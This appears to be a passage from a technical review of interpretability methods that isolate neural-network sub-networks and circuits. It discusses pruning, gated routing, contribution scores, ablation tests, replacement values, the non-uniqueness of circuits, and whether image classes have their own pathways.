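To find such cases, Khakzar and colleagues built a deliberately perverse pruning algorithm that keeps inactive neurons. It scores each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the output, which estimates the effect of removing it. It then removes the neuron with the lowest nonzero score, recalculates the scores and repeats. Inactive neurons score zero, so the algorithm never removes them.

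In the example, the scores are 4 for A, 2 for B, 4 for C and 0 for D, so the algorithm removes B. Nothing now suppresses D, which jumps to 6. The new scores are 10 for A, 4 for C and 6 for D, so C goes next:

| Neurons kept | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C and D | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A and D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

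A and D together reproduce the output exactly, although D was off in the intact network. A and C, which were both active and had the highest original scores, give an output of only 4, so the wrong pair does better on the pruning objective.

Khakzar and colleagues ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, keeping 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons it kept had been inactive in the intact network. How far this exceeds chance depends on how many neurons are normally inactive for a picture. The algorithm was designed to fail, so the result shows that the objective allows pathways made mostly of inactive neurons but doesn't show that practical methods find them.

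Distillation Guided Routing did much better. Of the top 10% of neurons by gate value, about 8% had been inactive. The share was higher when Khakzar and colleagues started the gates at random values between 0 and 1 instead of at 1, which Wang and colleagues had used without discussing the choice.

The gates' starting value probably matters because it affects which neurons are active when optimisation begins. When all gates are 1, the network's activations are unchanged, and an inactive neuron's gate can only shrink unless changes elsewhere activate the neuron. Random gates disturb every layer at once, so they may activate some of these neurons before the first step. If this is right, the method finds sensible pathways mainly because it starts near the original computation and stops after 30 steps, since a pathway far from that computation would satisfy the objective equally well.

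Khakzar and colleagues also generated pictures that maximise the network's response when only 2% of the neurons remain. For a photograph of figs, most pathways found by pruning produced noise, though routing with gates starting at 1 did not. Pathways chosen by the contribution scores described next produced recognisable figs. These are selected examples, but they agree with the counts of inactive neurons.

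### Selecting neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose to score each neuron's contribution to the response in the intact network, then keep the highest-scoring neurons. They use two scores, where a is the neuron's activation and Φ is the response:

- Taylor score = |a × ∂Φ/∂a|
- integrated-gradient score = a × ∫ ∂Φ(αa)/∂a dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The Taylor score is the same as in the perverse algorithm, but here it is calculated only once, before any neuron is removed. The other score averages the gradient as a layer's activations are raised from zero to their actual values in 50 steps. Conductance is similar, but it brightens the input picture instead of raising a hidden layer's activations.

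Both formulas multiply by the activation, so an inactive neuron always scores zero. This solves the problem of D by definition, but it also means the formulas miss any neuron that contributes by being inactive. For example, a network may recognise a bicycle partly because its engine detector is inactive, and a pathway of active neurons will leave out that detector.

A single cut-off applies to the whole network. Khakzar and colleagues justify this by noting that, with integrated gradients, the scores in each layer add up to the change in the response when that layer is set to zero. The scores therefore have the same units in every layer. But a layer with fewer neurons divides its total among fewer scores, so the cut-off may still favour some layers because of their size.

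### From a pathway to the input

The selected neurons can also show which pixels mattered. Khakzar and colleagues freeze every neuron outside the pathway at its activation for the given picture and leave the pathway's neurons free to change. They then calculate the gradient of the response with respect to each pixel, which they call the pathway gradient.

In the three-pixel network, for the picture with brightness 1, 3, 1, the "top" score is 2 × h1 − h2, or 3T + M − 3B while both neurons are active. Its gradient is (3, 1, −3). If the pathway contains only h1, h2 stays fixed at 3 and the score becomes 2(T + M − B) − 3. The gradient is now (2, 2, −2), which gives the middle pixel twice its previous weight. The score for this picture is still 3, but this isn't evidence that the right neurons were selected, because freezing the others always preserves the response to the original picture.

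A gradient describes the effect of pixels well only where the response is close to linear, and a ReLU network stays linear until a neuron switches on or off. If z is a neuron's input before the ReLU, the distance to its switching point is |z| divided by the length of z's gradient with respect to the picture. Freezing the other neurons doesn't change z for any neuron in the pathway. Neurons chosen by contribution are all active, so each has a positive z and a positive distance to its switching point. The reduced network is therefore linear in some region around the picture, because no pathway neuron switches there.

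The proof doesn't establish how large the region is. An intact ReLU network is also linear around almost every picture, except those that put a neuron exactly at its switching point. The pathway's linearity is therefore an advantage only if it holds over a larger region than the intact network's.

Khakzar and colleagues tested the pixel scores by removing the most important pixels, retraining the network on the altered pictures and measuring accuracy. If accuracy stays high, the scores have missed something that the network can learn from. Here are the results, averaged over different amounts of removal, with lower numbers being better:

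| Pixel scores | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap (bird species) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Pathway gradient, Taylor | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |

Pathway gradients clearly outperformed the pixel methods, but they only matched Grad-CAM, an older method that combines the channels of one late layer and uses no pathway. Smoothing the maps brought the best pathway result to 0.524 on CIFAR-10 and 0.090 on Birdsnap. Pathway gradients give a score for each pixel, whereas Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. Khakzar and colleagues regard the results as support for their pathways, but good pixel scores are indirect evidence for a set of neurons. They also didn't compute pixel scores from pruned pathways, which they considered senseless, so the tests don't compare the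 two ways of choosing neurons.

### What the remedy inherits from single-neuron scores

Contribution pathways replace a search over groups with a ranking of individual neurons, and so bring back the problem of neurons that act together. Suppose that A and B both have an activation of 1. If the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), either neuron alone keeps it at 1, so the two are interchangeable. If the output is ReLU(A + B − 1), the network needs both:

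| Organisation | Taylor score | Integrated-gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 0 each | 1/2 each |
| Jointly required | 1 each | 1/2 each |

Single ablation and the Shapley value gave these same numbers for the two organisations earlier. A pathway chosen by Taylor scores would omit both interchangeable neurons, and the output without them is 0. Integrated gradients avoid that mistake but can't distinguish neurons that are interchangeable from neurons that are both required. If the cut-off leaves room for only one more neuron, the function is preserved in the first case but breaks in the second.

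The pruning objective evaluates neurons as a group, so it would correctly keep just one of two interchangeable neurons, but keep both if both were required. However, it evaluates the group in a network damaged by pruning, where neurons may behave differently. Contribution scores describe the undamaged network, but they don't show whether the selected neurons work together. Both methods select neurons but not the connections between them.

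### Networks that generate pathways

Optimising gates for each picture takes many runs of the network. An alternative is to train a second model that predicts the pathway directly. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version, which gives most convolutional layers a small module that decides which filters to use for each picture. When used to detect adversarial pictures, its pathways reached an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.904 for Wang and colleagues' gates under the same conditions.

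However, Li and colleagues retrain the network along with the modules, so the pathways explain the retrained network, not the original. Their training also rewards filter choices that reveal the class. In one 56-layer ResNet trained without this reward, only 0.24% of filters switched on for some pictures and off for others. Adding the reward raised the share to 29%, so the training partly creates the differences between classes.

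Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, leave the original network unchanged. They train a generator that reads the activations of all the network's layers and produces a mask with a zero or one for every position in every channel. The generator is trained on the whole dataset with an objective much like Wang and colleagues', which rewards copying the network's output and penalises large masks. The size of the pathway can differ from picture to picture. They also pass class information from deep layers to the masks of earlier ones, because they want pictures of the same class to share neurons.

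The resulting pathways for inputs of the same class overlap more than those found by other methods. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the average overlap (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either pathway) was 40%, compared with 22% for Distillation Guided Routing and about 19% for the contribution methods. But a generator that learned one template per class would also score well on this measure, so a high overlap may reflect the generator more than the network it is supposed to explain.

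Lin and colleagues then combined the neurons that recur across a class's pathways into a mask and applied it to other pictures of the class. This raised an AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from its normal 77% to 100%. A simple explanation is that the mask provides information about the correct answer, because choosing the right mask requires knowing the picture's class. Lin and colleagues suggest instead that the mask removes noisy neurons. Accuracy also reached 100% with routing from random starting gates, the version that Khakzar and colleagues found unreliable. Applying the cat mask to pictures of dogs would show whether the network still recognises a dog.

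In a VGG-11 trained on shrunken ImageNet pictures, removing the generator's pathways, the contribution pathways or the routing pathways that started from 1 cut accuracy to below 1%. Removing the random-start pathways, whatever their size, left it at 88% to 89%, even though those pathways had reproduced the network's answers almost perfectly when kept alone. This is what Khakzar and colleagues' objection predicts, since removing a pathway makes little difference if most of its neurons were already inactive. The result needs repeating on an ordinary network, because Lin and colleagues trained this one on the same validation pictures they used for testing, and it had practically memorised them, with an accuracy of 99.9%.

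### Successors in 2025 and 2026

One response to the objection is to require agreement inside the network as well as at the output. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) train a small network for each picture to find the fewest pixels that preserve both the classifier's answer and its activations in several layers. They then run the picture through the classifier with the other pixels masked, keep the most active channels, and score each connection by multiplying the total size of its weights by the activity of the channel it comes from.

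Matching activations should discourage detours like D, but the match is only approximate. For a photograph of an Entlebucher dog, about 5% of the pixels were enough, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. This doubling suggests that the classifier doesn't process the masked picture quite like the original. The connection scores also ignore signs, and the evidence consists mainly of example pictures. Suhail and colleagues test whether the pixels are sufficient but don't run the same test on the channels.

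*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the idea behind the pathway gradient by computing pixel scores for the same picture from several subsets of hidden neurons. In one example, one subset connects the prediction "fox" to the animal's eyes and another to an ear.

Optimised gates are now also used to study language models. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses an objective similar to Wang and colleagues', with a term for copying the model's output and a penalty on the number of open gates. It adds a term that rewards the circuit for scoring the right answer above a wrong one by a set margin. When the full model is unsure or wrong, this term pushes the circuit away from the model's behaviour.

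Better search procedures don't remove the underlying problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides an algorithm that removes a component only if the remaining circuit still meets a chosen condition, and proves that no single component can be removed from the final circuit without violating that condition. If the condition concerns only the output, the pair A and D passes, because the output is 6 with both neurons and 0 if either is removed.

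*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that learned masks are very unlikely to withstand adversarial ablation, in which the removals are chosen to do as much harm as possible. Its reason is that earlier methods optimise a mask for exactly the ablation that the mask performs. The paper's method instead learns how important each part of the model is for each input, and uses those values to control a range of ablations.

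*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automated discovery methods from 30 random starts per task and compared circuits of equal size found by the same method. A more faithful circuit, meaning one that reproduced the full model more closely, could perform worse on new examples than a less faithful one.

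## What removing or isolating a sub-network proves

Alqahtani tested his class pathways by removing them and by keeping nothing else, which are tests of necessity and sufficiency. Two further tests are specificity, which concerns damage to other classes or tasks, and minimality, which concerns surplus parts. A sub-network can pass any one of the four and fail another:

| Test | What researchers do | What a pass supports | What a failure may mean |
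|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the sub-network, keep the rest | The behaviour depends on something in the sub-network | Other neurons can take over, or the sub-network plays no part |
| Sufficiency | Keep the sub-network, remove the rest | The sub-network can produce the behaviour, though others might too | The behaviour needs more neurons, or the removal disrupted the ones that stayed |
| Specificity | Remove the sub-network, measure other classes or tasks | The damage is mostly limited to one job | The sub-network does work that many jobs share |
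| Minimality | Remove the sub-network's parts one at a time | Every part contributes to the result | The sub-network contains surplus parts, perhaps alongside the right ones |

When two groups of neurons are redundant, meaning either can produce the behaviour without the other, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. When the behaviour requires both groups, each is necessary but neither is sufficient on its own.

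The two tests can also identify sets of very different sizes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies circuits for the concept of animacy in four language models. The circuits that could sustain the behaviour were often large, but disrupting only the 20 highest-ranked edges (connections between a model's components) reduced a score for how well the behaviour survived to below 0.1 in every model. This shows that those 20 edges are collectively necessary, but not that they are sufficient.

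Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three of the tests into statistical ones:

- Sufficiency: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs.
- Necessity: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

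They applied these tests to six published circuits. The two from networks with a hard-coded mechanism passed every test. Of the four from trained models, the circuit for continuing repeated text passed the tests for necessity and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for identifying indirect objects and for comparing years passed none.

A flawed circuit can still pass these strict tests. The sufficiency test counts only which side scores higher, not by how much, so a circuit that is far too confident on half of the inputs and far too hesitant on the rest would pass. A pass also means only that the data revealed no failure, and less data is less likely to reveal one.

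None of the three shows whether a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five language models by removing each task's circuit and measuring accuracy on all the tasks. They first built circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks (whole layers of neurons). Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did, or 5.4 points more with a different discovery method. Many of these circuits were necessary, but largely because they contained the same MLP blocks, which every task used.

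Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied between examples. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9% of each example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for the larger components.

### The same tests on one neuron

A single neuron rarely passes the necessity test, because large networks usually have others that can compensate. It is more likely to pass the specificity test. AlexNet's bed neuron comes close, but it matters for recognising both youth hostels and bedrooms, so it isn't dedicated to either. A single neuron passes the minimality test trivially, unless researchers also test its separate connections.

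Strict sufficiency is almost impossible to show, because one neuron can't run a large network alone. A weaker test is whether changing one neuron can redirect an otherwise intact network. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran a similar test on small language models, using questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the run on the original question, and the models then ranked Simba above Scar.

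This worked for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 8 of the 28 cases, a single neuron was enough to change the preferred answer, although the rest of the model still had to process the question and produce a name.

### What replaces the missing activation

A removed neuron still needs some value, because the next layer expects one. The common choices are:

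- zero
- the neuron's average over a set of inputs
- the value it takes when researchers add random noise to the input's internal representation
- a resampled value, which the neuron takes on another input

Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes its whole signal, while replacing it with an average or a resampled value removes only what varies between inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates the difference with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the model should complete with "Mary". If everything outside the circuit is set to zero, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, but if it is replaced with averages over similar sentences, the circuit only has to choose the right name.

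In another experiment, Yavuz studied 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B as the model chose between two options in questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded and new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were typically about 2.5 in size and varied by only about 0.12 between questions, so they supplied a nearly constant signal that the model relied on. They showed no sign of carrying information about a particular capital.

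Replacing a neuron's activation can also push a network outside its usual range. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on one picture in ten and 0 on the rest. Its average is 1, a value it never takes. Setting the neuron to zero changes its activation on only one picture in ten, while setting it to the average changes it on every picture. For a neuron that always stays near 2.5, zero is the unusual value. This may help explain why Morcos and colleagues found averages more damaging than zeros, while Amjad and colleagues found the reverse in a few networks. Resampling gives each neuron a realistic value, but it mixes values from two inputs, and the network may never produce that combination.

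Miller and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for the best-known language-model circuit, which identifies indirect objects in GPT-2. The score, called faithfulness, compares the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one with and without the rest of the network:

faithfulness = (circuit's preference / full model's preference) × 100%

The circuit's discoverers had reported 87% after replacing whole components outside the circuit with averages. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual edges instead, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. Resampled values gave lower percentages than averages, and some combinations of choices gave percentages below 0%, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name higher.

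The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing the circuit's preference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the preferences before dividing gives 89%, while averaging the two percentages gives 138%. A good average can also hide poor results on individual sentences, and Miller and colleagues found wide variation between sentences.

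The replacement value also affects which circuit researchers find. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran an automated method called ACDC, which goes through a model's edges and removes those with little effect. With the same cut-off, it kept an average of 353 edges when it substituted activations from altered sentences and 2,195 when it used zeros. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing both the replacement and the way scores were combined across examples produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086, where 1 means identical.

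Li and Subramani replaced the components they removed with zeros, then repeated their experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions about consistency and specificity. The choice of replacement may therefore matter less when comparing kinds of circuit than when deciding whether a particular edge belongs in a circuit.

### Different sub-networks that pass the same test

A sub-network that passes a test may not be the only one that could. In the three-pixel network, the candidate pathway for "top" runs from the three pixels through h1 to the "top" score. We can hold everything else at zero, apart from the fixed bias of 1 on the "bottom" score, and then go through the pixels' connections once, removing each one if the two pictures from the first section still get the right answers without it.

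If we try removing the bottom pixel's connection first, we find that we have to keep it, because without it the picture lit at the bottom scores 2 for "top" and 1 for "bottom". We can then remove the middle pixel's connection, but we have to keep the top pixel's. If we start with the middle pixel's connection instead, we can remove both it and the bottom pixel's. The two orders produce different pathways, and both answer correctly. Chen and colleagues found that ACDC's results also changed when they changed the arbitrary order in which it visited attention heads within a layer.

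In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternative circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly.

Next, they interpreted each circuit by matching its neurons to logic gates such as AND and OR. One neuron can match several gates. If a neuron's activation equals the number of its two inputs that are on, a threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

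Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that corresponded to each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced a step's value in the algorithm with its value from another input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the algorithm and the network gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

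The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts don't show how different the circuits are, since two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. The same is true of the 3,209 valid circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They searched only its last few layers, which had at most three neurons each, so the circuits could differ only there.

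They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Any explanation that reliably predicts or controls a network may be enough for someone with that goal, but identifying which algorithm the network runs requires stricter criteria. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Chen and colleagues extended the argument to pretrained language models. They searched GPT-2 for a sub-network that identifies indirect objects with the rest of the model set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two sub-networks had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both produced the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either one. Chen and colleagues explain this partly by the number of possible sets of edges, which is so large that different sets will add up to nearly the same output.

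Chen and colleagues describe the overlap of 96 edges between the two sub-networks as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46, and the excess may matter. When they removed either sub-network from GPT-2, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other sub-network's edges were still in place. If the remaining one were a spare, it should have taken over. Either the shared edges include some that both sub-networks need, or each sub-network works in isolation but not inside the damaged model.

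Further experiments suggest that shared edges play a role, though no single one is essential. Chen and colleagues found three edges that alone reached 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The three edges form a chain, so removing one already blocks any signal that travels the whole chain. The drop after removing a second must therefore come from blocking other routes that use these edges.

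The number of alternative sub-networks also depends on how demanding the test is. A test that only requires a sub-network to rank one name above another is loose. Khakzar and colleagues' perverse pruning showed that a sub-network can match an output through neurons the full network never used. When Chen and colleagues trained masks only to give the right answer, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6%, compared with 34% when the masks had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

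On a smaller scale, Yavuz found that in 17 of the 28 cases where all 12 neurons together changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model had a modest preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of 13 where it had a stronger preference. Many different small changes can reverse a close decision. The pattern needs an independent test because Yavuz chose the cutoff between modest and stronger preferences after seeing some of the data, and the models are small.

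Some variation between circuits is sampling noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuits found from four separate samples of 1,000 sentences and presents a method that makes them more alike without making them less faithful. It also finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so more data won't remove all the variation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a model may run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel, in which case more than one circuit could be right.

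Researchers disagree about whether alternative circuits are equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which circuits with different structures implemented the same computation, but its own measurements indicate that the circuits it found were not functionally interchangeable.

### From an effect to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues argue that the field needs an explicit logic for inferring mechanisms from such results. They start from the premise that every conclusion depends on the measurement, including the replacement value and the score. They distinguish causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (the operation the component performs). Necessity and sufficiency tests establish at most causal relevance.

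Temporarily silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region, singing recovers. The immediate effect includes disruption to other regions, so it overstates how much singing depends on the silenced region.

A better experiment compares interventions for which rival explanations predict different results. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, activity there soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the planning period ended. Together, the results suggest that each side can maintain the plan and help restore the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

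Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same across conditions, such as an algorithm that persists while the components running it change. Such an explanation doesn't depend on one exact list of edges, so it can hold even when the circuit isn't unique. But their principles set no thresholds, so researchers who accept all of them could still disagree about whether a particular circuit meets them.

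### Controls that strengthen the claim

A removal experiment needs a comparison that shows what would happen if the claim were false. Leavitt and Morcos made this point in 2020, citing methods that highlight the important parts of a picture. Many of those methods produced nearly the same highlights after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, so the highlights revealed little about what the network had learned.

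For sub-networks, the basic control is to remove a random set of equal size. It should also contain the same kinds of component. MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B, but up to 41% of some circuits, so an unrestricted random set would contain too few of them. Li and Subramani matched both size and type, and drew the random set from outside the circuit. Their measure of necessity is:

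necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If a model's accuracy is 80% when intact, 60% without a random set the same size as the circuit, and 20% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5. Comparing the circuit's removal only with the intact model would give (80 − 20)/80, or 0.75, which would include the damage caused by any removal of that size.

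Shi and colleagues use random circuits in a similar way to test sufficiency, measuring how often a proposed circuit matches the model's behaviour more closely than a random one does. Researchers can make the test harder by choosing stronger random circuits, so a pass means little without a description of the random circuits used.

A random set of neurons is not a sufficient control. Yavuz's capital-city neurons easily outperformed random neurons but showed no sign of carrying information about the question. A second control, using activations from other questions, exposed this problem and is useful whenever the claim concerns specific content.

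Testing on held-out inputs helps rule out a sub-network that merely fits the examples used to find it. Li and Subramani found their circuits with 1,000 examples per task and measured accuracy on 200 others. Yavuz's capital-city neurons also had nearly the same effect on ten new questions. Such tests show that an effect generalises, but they don't identify its cause.

The remaining control is a network whose mechanism researchers already know. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small network built like a language model. Shi and colleagues took their two hard-coded circuits from such networks, and both passed all three strict tests, so the tests can at least detect a clean mechanism.

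Even in a compiled network, which edges belong in the circuit depends on the replacement value. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled network that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's values with zeros destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but values resampled from another input preserve it, so the edge is unnecessary. Earlier researchers had searched with resampled values but scored the results against the circuit for zeros, and their three discovery methods all appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both steps and searched for edges throughout, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

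Compiled networks are also an easy test for a method. Each one runs a single known program, whereas a trained network may contain interchangeable neurons or several partial copies of an algorithm. A method that fails on a compiled network is unreliable, but passing this test doesn't guarantee that it will work on a trained network.

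## Whether each class has a sub-network of its own

A sub-network is specific to a class only if other classes make little use of it. There is no obvious reason for an image classifier to be organised this way, since different classes share features. Cats and dogs both have fur, and cars and trucks both have wheels. Experiments have given conflicting results, partly because researchers use different methods to choose which parts of the network to test.

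### One-class networks cut from VGG-16

Yu and colleagues make a strong case that classes have separate sub-networks. They cut one-class networks out of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, scoring each filter for each class in two ways, by its average absolute activation on pictures of the class and by the total size of the gradient of the class score with respect to the filter's activations. In the layer they display, they found similar filters with both scores. They also generated the picture that activates each filter most strongly, and the pictures for the top three "cat" filters showed cat-like patterns.

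Most filters in the later layers responded mainly to a single class. To build each one-class network, Yu and colleagues ranked the filters in each of the last six convolutional layers by the product of the two scores and kept the top 52 of 512 in each layer. They set the biases of the output neurons to zero and did no retraining. Accuracy collapsed when they kept fewer filters.

The reduced networks recognised their own class well but were much worse at rejecting the others. On average, they accepted 98.6% of the pictures of their own class, ranging from 95% for cats to 100% for four of the classes. They also accepted 11.0% of the pictures from other classes. Because nine pictures in ten come from other classes, a typical one-class network tested on 1,000 pictures per class would accept 986 pictures correctly and 990 wrongly.

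Yu and colleagues describe the paths of different classes as "almost exclusive", but they don't report how many filters any two paths share, or how well 52 randomly chosen filters would perform. Separate paths are possible for CIFAR-10, because ten classes with 52 filters each would need 520 filters, about as many as a layer has. If each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had a path of that width, each filter would belong to about 100 paths on average.

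### Clusters that ignore class labels

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, worked in the opposite direction. They divided the network into groups without using class labels, then checked whether the groups mattered more to some classes than to others:

1. Link the neurons to form a graph. The strength of a link is either the size of the weights between two neurons or the squared rank correlation of their activations.
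2. Use spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them, to form 16 clusters (32 for ImageNet networks).
3. Split each cluster by layer, so that every group lies within one layer.
4. Compare each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

They clustered the whole network at once and also each layer separately, which makes four versions with the two kinds of link.

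To measure a group's effect, the researchers removed its neurons and recorded the fall in overall accuracy. They also recorded the difference in accuracy loss between the most and least damaged classes. This difference is 0 if every class loses 30 points, and 30 if one class loses 30 points and the others lose nothing. They then generated a picture to activate the whole group as strongly as possible. A strong response suggests that the neurons detect related features, though those features need not belong to one class.

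Hod and colleagues ranked each group against its random counterparts and combined the ranks into a Fisher statistic. Its value is about 0.98 if the groups are no different from random ones, and higher if unusually many of them rank near the top. These are the lowest and highest values across the four versions:

| Network and dataset | Fall in overall accuracy | Difference between classes | Response to a generated picture |
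|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46–2.13 | 0.91–1.03 | 1.21–1.36 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.10–1.73 | 0.70–0.94 | 1.02–1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.97–2.12 | 1.00–2.67 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 0.49–0.70 | 1.72–1.90 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.92–1.13 | not reported |

Many groups of neurons were important to the network's overall accuracy, and the neurons in them tended to respond to common features. But the groups were rarely more class-specific than random groups, and in VGG-16 on ImageNet they were less class-specific.

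### Why the results conflict

The main exception in the table is VGG on CIFAR-10, the same kind of network and dataset that Yu and colleagues used. With links based on weights, the statistic for the difference between classes was 2.12 when Hod and colleagues clustered the whole network and 1.27 when they clustered each layer. The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A few of these groups affected the classes very unevenly, but most were not class-specific. On a second scale, where 1 means equal to the average random group, the groups averaged only 0.41.

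Differences in depth explain little of the remaining conflict. Yu and colleagues looked for separate paths only in the last six layers, whereas Hod and colleagues combined the results from all the convolutional layers they clustered. Including early layers with no class preference would dilute any effect. However, each group is compared only with random groups from its own layer, so these layers would move the statistic towards 0.98 and can't explain values as low as 0.49.

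How the groups are formed probably matters more. All four versions of the clustering gave similar results, but none used labels. Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so a neuron that cats activate and one that cats suppress can end up in the same cluster. There are also too few clusters, at 32, for each of the 1,000 classes to have its own. Yu and colleagues selected filters by label, which can find the filters for a class even if they are scattered over many clusters.

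The two studies also ran different tests. Yu and colleagues kept a path and removed the other filters in the upper layers, which tests whether the path is sufficient for its class. Hod and colleagues removed a group and compared the damage to each class, which tests whether the group is specific to one class. If the cat path and the dog path shared a set of fur detectors, each path would work when kept, but removing the fur detectors would harm both classes. To test whether the cat path is exclusive to cats, researchers would need to remove its filters from the intact network and measure accuracy on the other nine classes.

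### Removing the weights of one class

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) reports a similar test on weights instead of filters. The paper argues that neurons can act as mere wires, so two classes may share a neuron but use different weights. In the three-pixel network, for example, h1 feeds both outputs, but through a separate weight for each.

Their method freezes a trained network and gives each weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. At each step, it draws random masks of zeros and ones from these probabilities, measures the network's loss and adjusts the probabilities. A penalty lowers the probability of any weight that the task doesn't need. At the end, the method keeps the weights with a probability above 0.5. The masks can't rescale a weight, so they can change the computation less than Wang and colleagues' gates can.

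Csordás and colleagues first trained a control mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They then trained ten more masks, each with one class left out, which should remove the weights needed only for that class. They always applied the control mask to the output layer, so the missing class's output neuron stayed connected. Disconnecting that neuron therefore can't explain their results, though it might explain those for Alqahtani's digit classifier.

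In a small convolutional network trained with dropout, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60%, depending on the class. In a 110-layer ResNet, it fell by almost 100%. Accuracy on the other classes fell little. When Csordás and colleagues trained the small network without dropout, the drops were roughly 30% to 40% smaller, so how separate the classes' sub-networks are depends partly on training.

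The network's mistakes showed which classes were related. Without the weights for airplanes, it classified many airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Removing the weights for cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa, presumably because the network had lost evidence for the main competing class. Trucks and cars were also closely linked. The pattern was similar in all the networks tested, which suggests that it comes mainly from the pictures.

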